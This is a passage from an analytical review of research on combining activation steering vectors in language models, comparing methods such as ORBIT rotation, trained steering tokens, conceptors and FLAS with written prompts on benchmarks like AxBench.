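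The test is weakened because the perpendicular step applies only when both traits use the same layer. For all other pairs, the two methods are identical. If half of the pairs shared a layer, an improvement of 6 points on those pairs would appear as 3 points in the table. The table also omits the most obvious control, adding both vectors at the same layer at full strength without changing either. The "Different layers" method is close to this control, since it moves one vector down by only one layer when the two would share a layer.

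The perpendicular step has a more basic problem too, because it protects the first vector at the second one's expense. Suppose both vectors have length 1, and a later layer reads each concept by projection, as in the overlap formula. The sum then contains this much of each concept:

| Cosine similarity | Method | Along the first vector | Along the second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | Plain sum | 0.55 | 0.55 |
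| −0.45 | Perpendicular step | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.46 | Plain sum | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 0.46 | Perpendicular step | 1.00 | 1.25 |

When the vectors are opposed, the perpendicular step restores the first concept completely but leaves even less of the second than the plain sum does. In Llama, the first trait came out stronger (63.9 compared with 49.0), but the tuned mean was just as lopsided without the step.

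The results count against the idea that perpendicular vectors are enough for composition, but they don't refute the conjecture that perpendicularity is necessary, because two perpendicular vectors can still fail by being too strong together. Also, a vector made perpendicular by removing part of it is different from one that is naturally perpendicular. If sarcasm and hyperbole overlap because sarcastic people exaggerate, removing the overlap removes some of what makes the text sarcastic. A proper test of the conjecture would apply many pairs with different natural cosines at the same layer and total strength, then plot the loss against the cosine. The 36 writing traits alone give 630 pairs.

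### Rotation instead of addition

The cosines in the table come from *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026), which measured them at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. The cosines changed with depth, so the same pair could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Among the vectors for a separate set of character traits, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. A plain sum at layer 7 would therefore point mostly in the direction of the longest vector.

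Their method, also called ORBIT, turns part of the activation instead of adding a sum to it:

1. For each trait, take the mean-difference vector and the main direction in which the individual differences vary around it. Combine these directions for all the traits into one small subspace.
2. At each token, measure how far the activation points along each trait's vector. Ignore any trait for which the value is positive. If it is negative, give the trait a weight equal to the size of the shortfall.
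3. Add up the trait directions with these weights to get a target direction.
4. Split the activation into a part inside the subspace and a part outside. Turn the inside part to the target without changing its length, and leave the rest alone.

If two traits are perpendicular and the extra directions are ignored, an activation with values of −3 and −1 becomes 3 and 1, so the model now gets both traits. But an activation with values of −3 and 1 becomes 3.2 and 0, which corrects the first trait and erases the second, which was already there. The first trait therefore replaces the second at that token, although both could still show up over a whole reply.

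Rotating an activation without changing its length made text less fluent in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, but ORBIT mostly kept coherence between 84 and 90 out of 100. A likely reason is that ORBIT leaves the part of the activation outside the subspace at full size, whereas rotating the whole activation shrinks that part.

The researchers compared ORBIT with adding the vectors on three models, using five tones of voice and five character traits. Their main measure, geometric gain, takes the geometric mean of the changes in the trait scores, ignoring their signs, and makes the result negative unless every trait has improved. For the tones, it came out as follows:

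| | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, added vectors | 2.52 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT | 2.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, added vectors | 3.31 | 1.18 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORBIT | 3.30 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added vectors | 2.54 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORBIT | 2.94 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

ORBIT does better with several tones, but it also loses most of its effect as their number grows. Its positive values are averages over many combinations, so they don't confirm Ghasemi and colleagues' reading that all the tones improve together. With three tones in Llama-3.2-3B, the gain was 0.02, but the weakest tone fell by 0.99 points on average, the same as with added vectors.

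It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from rotation. The full method adds a small vector after rotating, because rotation alone does little when an activation contains hardly any of the trait. For pairs of character traits in Qwen, the average score was 2.13 with vectors added at zero strength, which should be the same as no steering. The score was 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with rotation and addition. So most of the gain came from adding vectors, though at every layer and only to tokens that lacked the trait.

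Conciseness and expertise, the most opposed pair, provide a useful test of the geometric explanation. Without steering, replies scored 5.75 for conciseness and 7.50 for expertise. ORBIT raised these scores to 6.38 and 7.69, and averaging separate rotations did almost as well, at 6.13 and 7.69. Steering toward a casual tone and away from an expert one had a much larger effect, raising the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowering the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41. Part of the reason may be that casual replies tend to sound less expert anyway, whereas expert answers usually need some length, a conflict with conciseness that no change in the geometry can remove.

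### Instructions compressed into tokens

Another way to avoid adding vectors together is to give each property its own position in the prompt. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one artificial token for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in French, using 10 to 50 words, or writing in lower case. Training kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the token's embedding until the model responded to the token as it would to the written instruction.

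They then trained one more token to mean "and", using pairs of behaviours, and placed it between the two behaviour tokens. They held back four behaviours from this second stage to see whether the "and" token would work with them too. A reply counted as correct only if it met all the requirements. These are the percentages for Qwen3-8B, where "new" means that a combination includes at least one of the four held-back behaviours:

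| Method | Two behaviours | Two, new | Three behaviours | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Trained tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Trained tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Tokens and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The added vectors failed almost completely, but this baseline provides little evidence about composition. The replies scored 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the additions had broken the model's output too badly to show whether the behaviours could combine. A lower coefficient might have avoided this. A constant vector is also a poor fit for some of the behaviours. A vector for brevity can make every sentence shorter, but to hit a range of 10 to 50 words, the model has to keep track of how much it has written.

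The trained behaviour tokens match written instructions on familiar pairs of behaviours and beat them by 5 percentage points on new pairs. The tokens occupy separate positions, so attention can relate them to each other and to the question. In Ramesh and Li's experiments, two prompts also combined better at separate positions than in a sum. However, when Radevski and colleagues added a fourth behaviour in Qwen3-14B, the tokens' score fell to 53.5%, below the 64.4% for written instructions.

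### Why the studies disagree

Kang and colleagues conclude that adding vectors can work, while Subbiah and colleagues find serious limits, although both teams used Llama-3.1-8B and tried steering at separate layers. Much of the disagreement arises because Kang's team tested two vectors against a written prompt, whereas Subbiah's team tested them against a single vector. Steering that loses a quarter of its effect when a second vector is added can still work better than a prompt the model tends not to follow.

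The properties also differ in how independent they are. Language and length are nearly independent, because almost any answer can be in German and almost any answer can be short. Writing traits are less independent, because a sentence has limited room for a simile, an aside in brackets and a rhetorical question. The same limit would apply if a model were prompted to use them. The writing study doesn't include a prompt that asks for both traits, so we can't tell how much of the 15.7 to 40.1 points any method could have kept.

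The two teams also used different strengths and layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first team added a language vector of length 4 at layer 6 and a conciseness vector of length 6 at layer 14. The unit mean at layer 16 gives each of two writing traits a length of only 2, which is probably why it kept the text coherent but lost much of the traits. The runs with tuned coefficients used stronger vectors, but added both within a few layers of each other in the middle of the model. With eight layers between the two additions, the model can incorporate the first vector into its representation of the answer before the second is added. Neither team ran a test that varied only this distance, so its effect is still a guess.

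The German answer about vaccines would probably lose points on a 100-point coherence scale. But the language experiments use a three-point relevance scale, on which a response can get full marks if it is clearly relevant, coherent and meaningful, and the judge doesn't score grammar separately.

### Scoring each property separately

The scoring also limits what these experiments can show about blending. Most of them score each property on its own and then combine the averages, which can miss even coexistence. Imagine two sets of replies to the same prompts:

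- In the first set, half the replies are in German at full length, and the other half are in English and 90% shorter.
- In the second set, half the replies are in German and 90% shorter, and the other half are in English at full length.

Both sets score 0.5 for language and 0.45 for conciseness, but only the second contains any replies that are both German and short. If every reply is relevant, the harmonic mean is about 0.57 for both sets.

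Another problem is that a judge's score for one tone seems to depend on what else it has to score. In the ORBIT experiments, unsteered replies from Llama-3.2-3B averaged 3.80 when the judge scored one tone, 5.06 when it scored two and 5.22 when it scored three. Each tone appears in the same number of pairs and the same number of triples, so these averages should be equal unless the prompts differed. The 1.26-point rise from one tone to two is larger than the 0.88 points that ORBIT added for pairs. Comparisons between methods are still fair when the number of tones is the same.

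Radevski and colleagues avoid the first problem by requiring every reply to meet all the constraints. This shows that the properties coexist in one text, but it doesn't test integration, because once an answer is in Spanish and under 50 words, there is nothing further to integrate.

Some pairs of writing traits can be integrated, such as using similes and writing like a children's book. A summary that blends the two might say that the economy slowed down like a puppy after a long walk. Another might use simple sentences but compare the central bank to a hedge fund unwinding its positions. Scoring each trait separately could give both summaries about the same result, because both contain a simile and both are at least partly in the right style. To tell them apart, a judge would have to consider whether a child would understand the simile.

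An experimenter could test any metric of this kind on spliced text. They would steer one reply towards similes and another towards the children's-book style, then alternate sentences from the two. The model can't have combined the two properties, because no run used both vectors. If the spliced text scores as well as text steered with both vectors, the metric doesn't measure whether the model combined the properties. A separate coherence score would detect the clumsiest splices, but not a splice of two paragraphs that each make sense.

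### Answers that require two functions

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) ran a test that does need a combined answer. They steered GPT-J towards two functions at once, such as finding a word's antonym and translating from English into French. For "hot", the right answer is "froid", the French for "cold".

For the additive method, they averaged the activations at the end of prompts that demonstrate one function, did the same for the other, and added the mean of the two results. They didn't subtract any negative examples, so this is closer to adding mixing prompts than most of the experiments with contrast pairs. Their alternative replaces each vector with a matrix called a conceptor:

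C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

Here R records how strongly the activations for a function vary in each direction and which numbers vary together, I is the identity matrix, and a is a setting that controls how much the matrix lets through. Multiplying an activation by C keeps the directions that are prominent for that function and shrinks the others. To combine two functions, they use a version of logical AND:

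C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

In a direction where both matrices keep 0.9 of the activation, the combined matrix keeps 0.82. Where one keeps 0.9 and the other 0.1, the combined matrix keeps just under 0.1, while averaging the two matrices would keep 0.5. The combined matrix therefore mainly keeps what both functions use.

The combined conceptors beat the averaged vectors on all three pairs of functions. For antonyms and French, they also beat a single vector made from examples of the combined task. This is some of the best evidence that an experimenter can combine two separately recorded functions and get an answer that depends on both. The base prompt demonstrates neither function, whereas the concept vectors in the experiments by Opiełka and colleagues needed examples already in the prompt.

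The result is weaker evidence against averaging. Used alone, the added vectors produced the right antonym only 20.5% of the time and the right French word 18.9% of the time. If the two steps succeeded independently, the combined answer would be right in about 4% of cases. Conceptors were right 52.1% and 59.0% of the time, which would give about 31%. The averaged vectors may have failed because each was already weak and averaging halved it. A fairer comparison would use functions that both methods perform equally well alone, then count how often each method gives the combined answer, only the antonym, or only the translation.

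## What this means for activation engineering beside prompting

Turner and colleagues suspect that steering could produce combinations that no prompt can. If added activations only did what a prompt does, most people would have little reason to use them. Their example is a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and mathematicians who write awkwardly. The model may have the abilities it needs to write eloquent mathematics, but its training data contains none, so it correctly treats such text as improbable. Adding activations might activate both abilities together.

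### Eloquent mathematics

The argument has four steps:

1. The model has separate mechanisms for eloquence and for mathematics, and both can be active in the same run.
2. It predicts its training text accurately, so it gives a low probability to text that is both eloquent and mathematical.
3. There may therefore be no prompt that gets it to write such text.
4. Added activations can start both mechanisms, and the later layers will turn the result into text with both properties.

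Turner and colleagues call the gap between what a model can do and what people can get out of it an "elicitation overhang". As precedents, they cite telling a model to think step by step and showing it worked examples, which both raise test scores without changing the weights. But both are prompting techniques, so they are evidence that better prompts help, not that prompts can't elicit everything a model can do.

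The third step is the weakest. A text can be improbable overall and still be likely after the right prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Here is a proof in which every sentence is a pleasure to read". The imagined model has never seen that sentence either, so its accuracy on the training text doesn't determine what it will write next, which depends on how it generalises. The fourth step depends on generalisation too, because the later layers have never received strong eloquence and strong mathematics together. The argument therefore works only if the model copes well with an unfamiliar sum of activations but badly with an unfamiliar request. This is possible, since the early layers might fail to turn the request into the right activations, but it seems less likely for chat models, which developers train to follow many kinds of unusual requests.

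To test the argument, an experimenter could train a small model on poems and proofs with no overlap, then search hard for a prompt that produces eloquent proofs, using both automated methods and worked examples. They would then add an eloquence vector and a mathematics vector and score each text for both properties. Steering would confirm the argument if it produced eloquent proofs much more often than the best prompt did, at similar fluency. No one seems to have run a direct test of this kind yet.

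The closest experiment, in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities (2024)*, tracks whether an image generator can combine concepts it hasn't seen together, in one case gender and wearing a hat. During generation, the experimenters add or subtract the part of the conditioning vector (the model's internal version of the prompt) that corresponds to a concept. In the gender and hat case, accuracy with these changes rises after roughly 500,000 training steps, while ordinary prompting still performs poorly. The model can apparently produce the combination before it can do so from an ordinary prompt.

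This supports the first and fourth steps of the argument, at least for images. It only partly supports the third step, because the paper compares changing the vector with what it calls naive prompting, and a cleverer prompt might have worked. The paper also describes a later phase of training in which the model learns to connect its inputs with the concepts it already represents, so the advantage of changing the vector may be temporary.

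A theorem in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) looks like stronger support. It states that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. Prompts are made of whole tokens, so they can all be listed, and each gives a single point at a given layer and position. These points fill none of the space between them, so a steered activation has practically no chance of landing exactly on one. The proof covers random vectors and mean-difference vectors. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one position will almost surely miss at the next.

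But the theorem is about exact equality. It applies even to a steering vector a millionth of the usual length, which would leave the output unchanged. Many different activations lead to the same words, so a prompt can produce the same text as steering without producing the same activations. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to the steered activations, and their proof doesn't cover rounding in real computers. The proof therefore doesn't show that a prompt can't produce eloquent mathematics.

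### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model has to answer an everyday instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the task is quite close to mixing two prompts.

A language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. For the prompting condition, another language model writes a prompt about the concept, which goes before the instruction. The other methods learn from up to 144 example replies per concept, half with the concept and half without.

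| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average of all settings tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small edit to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights (20 concepts, 2B only) | 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning a small addition to the weights (LoRA) | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
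| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

The mean-difference vectors did very badly, with an average of 0.239, which is what you would get if about one reply in eight were perfect and the others each failed on something. The larger model used prompts much better than the smaller one, while the vectors improved at one of its two layers and got slightly worse at the other.

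The same vectors were very good at recognising concepts in a separate test, where passages with the concept usually scored higher along the vector than passages without it. They averaged 0.942 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, slightly better than asking a language model to judge. So a vector can identify a concept reliably and still be poor at making the model write about it.

Part of the failure may come from how Wu and colleagues made the vectors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model wrote the negative ones. The negative examples also mixed ordinary text, code and mathematics, regardless of the concept. The difference of means therefore includes differences in the two models' writing styles and often in genre. Matched contrast pairs might have done better, though probably not four times better.

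Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the case against autoencoders. Using features that they selected and labelled with supervision, they got close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. That is a big improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting.

The average over 500 concepts also hides differences between kinds of property. *What Can We Actually Steer? (2025)* compares steering with prompting by category. These are the average scores, with prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B:

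| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The paper's explanation is that steering brings out dispositions the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge or a complex identity. This fits the writing-trait experiments, in which a formal tone was easier to add than rhyme. An imitation of a public figure also needs particular facts and phrases at particular moments, and a constant vector can't control when they appear. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to blend two prompts, because the second prompt usually supplies content as well as a mood.

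### Two methods that do better

One newer method gets much better vectors out of ordinary prompts. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, start with 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model what it thinks of each. Half of the prompts begin with an extra instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The method then has three steps:

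1. At each layer, choose the token near the end of the prompt that pays the most attention to the extra instruction.
2. Fit a small predictor that estimates, from that token's activation, how much attention it pays to the instruction. The direction that matters most to the predictor becomes the vector.
3. Add the vectors at the layers where this attention is reliably high. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding them at nearly all layers worked best.

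The full method steered Llama-3.1-8B successfully on about 95% of 512 concepts (fears, moods, places people love, experts and personas), compared with under 50% for earlier methods. Switching from one formatting token to the next was alone enough to cut the share of fears the model expressed from 75% to 9%. Some failures that look like evidence against concept vectors may therefore come from reading the vector from the wrong place.

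However, the main comparisons are with other steering methods, not with prompting. Each vector comes from a model that has just read an instruction to behave in the desired way, so the obvious control is to leave the instruction in the prompt and count how often that works. Without this control, we can't tell from the 95% whether the vector works as well as the instruction it came from.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, do make the comparison with prompting, on AxBench. Their method, FLAS, replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network. The network looks at the current activation and a written description of the concept, moves the activation a little, looks again, and repeats:

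hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, concept)

Here v is the network's output, N is the number of steps (three in the main experiments), and T sets the total strength. If v were the same vector every time, this would be ordinary steering with a coefficient of T.

On concepts that the network hadn't seen in training, FLAS scored 1.015 in the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. In the larger model it scored 1.113, compared with 1.091. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller model's score is about ±0.046, and if the larger model's score is equally uncertain, a lead of 0.022 could easily be chance. FLAS also had the advantage of training on examples for 16,000 concepts, which the prompted model did not have. That dataset was built with GPT-4o-mini, which also scored the replies. A fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on the same examples to follow a written request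 for a concept.

FLAS is also very different from adding one prompt's activations to another's. Its network has 97.6 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger one, and it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting in the smaller model. Each token of the base prompt uses attention to select information from the description of the concept. When Jin and colleagues cut off the description by disabling this attention, the score fell to 0.109. As in Ramesh and Li's experiments, the second text was most useful when attention could reach it at its own positions. FLAS is evidence that changing activations can bring a second text into a run very effectively, but a plain sum is a poor way to do it.

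### Summaries with a vector, a prompt or both

Prompts and steering vectors can be used together. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested each alone and both together on summarisation, where the output has to stay faithful to a source. Thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

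They made a mean-difference vector for each property, using 100 contrast pairs for sentiment, readability and toxicity. For each topic, they used 49 pairs that contrasted a description of that topic with descriptions of the others. They added the vectors in the middle to late layers, at strengths from −5 to 5, and scored the summaries with automatic measures, usually 250 per setting. The prompts asked for a summary of a fixed length, sometimes with an added instruction such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints".

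These results are for the smallest Llama model on news articles. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and reading level is a US school grade. For reading level, the "less" prompt asks for complex language and the "more" prompt for simple language.

| | Vector at −2 | Vector at −1 | Prompt for less | Neutral prompt | Prompt for more | Vector at 1 | Vector at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
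| Focus on the topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reading level | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At a strength of 1, the vector has about the same effect as the prompt, but at 2 it is far stronger for sentiment and topic. However, this model has only a billion parameters, and prompts become more effective as models grow. Braun and colleagues found the two methods about equally strong in the larger models.

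Stronger steering makes the text worse. In a check on 250 summaries steered for readability, GPT-5-mini rated fluency at 0.98 out of 1 without steering, 0.93 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at 2. Faithfulness to the source went from 0.93 to 0.92 to 0.69. Sentiment steering did less damage, and in Llama 8B the summaries stayed about equally close to the reference summaries up to a strength of 1.5. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. So steering alone beats a prompt without spoiling the text only in a narrow range of strengths.

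As the steering strength increases, the summaries first include made-up facts that suit the vector, such as good news that isn't in the article, and later repeat words associated with the property. Invented good news can fit the article so well that a reader would call the result a perfect blend of concepts, but the summary still fails because it should find something positive in the source instead of adding it.

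At moderate strength, some of the outputs combine tone and topic quite impressively. In one chat, John complains about his job and arranges to meet Cassandra for drinks. With a positive vector, Qwen 32B wrote that the plan "adds a friendly, hopeful touch", and with a negative vector, that it "barely offsets his sense of helplessness". The vector changed how the model interpreted a particular event, which a list of cheerful or gloomy words couldn't easily do, although the researchers did choose this example.

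### Effects on properties nobody asked for

Braun and colleagues also checked whether steering one property changed the others. Mostly it didn't, until the steering was strong enough to damage the text. The exception was that steering towards toxicity also made the sentiment more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment didn't make Qwen 32B's summaries noticeably more toxic. The researchers' explanation is that toxic text is usually negative, but not necessarily the other way round.

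Prompting for toxic summaries also lowered their sentiment, the same side effect that steering had. This suggests that the effect comes from a connection between toxicity and sentiment rather than from an accident in the vectors. Most steering experiments leave out this comparison with prompts. It is a good control because if a prompt causes the same side effect, cleaning up the vector won't remove it without changing the property.

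These runs used one vector at a time, so the result doesn't contradict the losses that other teams found when they added several.

### Does the combination beat either one alone?

The combined runs paired positive steering strengths with the encouraging prompt and negative strengths with the discouraging one. This gave stronger control over all four properties than steering or prompting alone. Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of about ±0.5 at a strength of ±0.5, whereas with steering alone it took a strength of about ±1.5. In Llama 3B, moderate strengths raised toxicity substantially only when the prompt also encouraged it.

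A lower strength damages the text less, so Braun and colleagues conclude that combining a prompt with steering offers the best balance between control and quality. This is convincing for sentiment. But at the same strength, the combination can hurt the text more than steering alone, as it did for topic in a Qwen model at strengths above 1. A prompt alone still preserves quality best, so for someone who needs only a modest change, adding the vector lowers quality without much benefit.

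It is less clear that the prompt and the vector have any combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. In the small Llama model, the encouraging prompt raised sentiment by 0.35 and the vector at strength 1 raised it by 0.28. If these effects added, using both would bring the score to about 0.55, and a score well above that would suggest an interaction. The combined runs make this hard to judge because they used the neutral prompt at strength 0, so the step from 0 to 0.5 includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as the effect of the vector. In Gemma 12B, the prompt may have accounted for most of the change. Running the encouraging prompt at every strength, including 0, would separate the two effects.

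The prompts were also rather mild. The researchers used fixed wordings, so a stronger request, such as "be extremely optimistic", might have closed some of the gap. An experiment that tests the vector at eleven strengths should also test several wordings of the prompt.

### What steering costs in practice

Steering does have practical advantages. A vector can come from a single pair of prompts, as "Love" minus "Hate" does, and even the summary vectors needed only about a hundred pairs. One copy of the model can serve many users with different vectors. Adding a vector takes almost no computation and uses none of the space available for the prompt. The strength is also adjustable, which is useful when somebody wants a text only slightly simpler. The effect doesn't always increase with strength, though. In the small Llama model, the reading level fell from 12.6 to 10.2 at a strength of 1 and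 then rose to 11.1 at 2.

Some models also respond badly to written requests. Turner and colleagues report that prompting OPT, a model without instruction training, to be less toxic raised its toxicity from 0.134 to 0.200 and made its text much less fluent. Their vector lowered toxicity slightly. The vector's advantage over prompting shrinks as models get better at following instructions.

The most basic obstacle to steering is access. Only people who run the model themselves, or the company that provides it, can steer it. Someone who uses the model through a chat window or an ordinary programming interface can change only the text.

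Steering also takes more tuning than prompting. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on 10 instructions for each concept, which makes 140 replies per concept, or 70,000 for 500 concepts at one layer of one model. A prompt doesn't need this search, although a careful user will try a few versions. FLAS avoids searching for each concept by using the same strength for all of them, but someone first has to train a network for each model. The attention-guided method selects tokens and layers automatically, but still needs a suitable coefficient.

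Braun and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of coherence by not adding the steering vector at tokens where the activation already pointed further towards the property than the average positive example did. The text was better, but the steering effect was usually weaker, so this method is partly another way of steering less.

Someone who runs their own model can reasonably combine a clear prompt with a moderate steering vector to adjust a broad property such as tone. The case for using a vector to add a whole second prompt is much weaker. A user who wants a text about winning a poetry competition with a broken leg can ask for exactly that, and can also specify whose leg it is and whether the injury came before or after the prize. Summing two prompts does not reliably convey those details, and being able to adjust the strength of the broken-leg prompt does little to make up for that.
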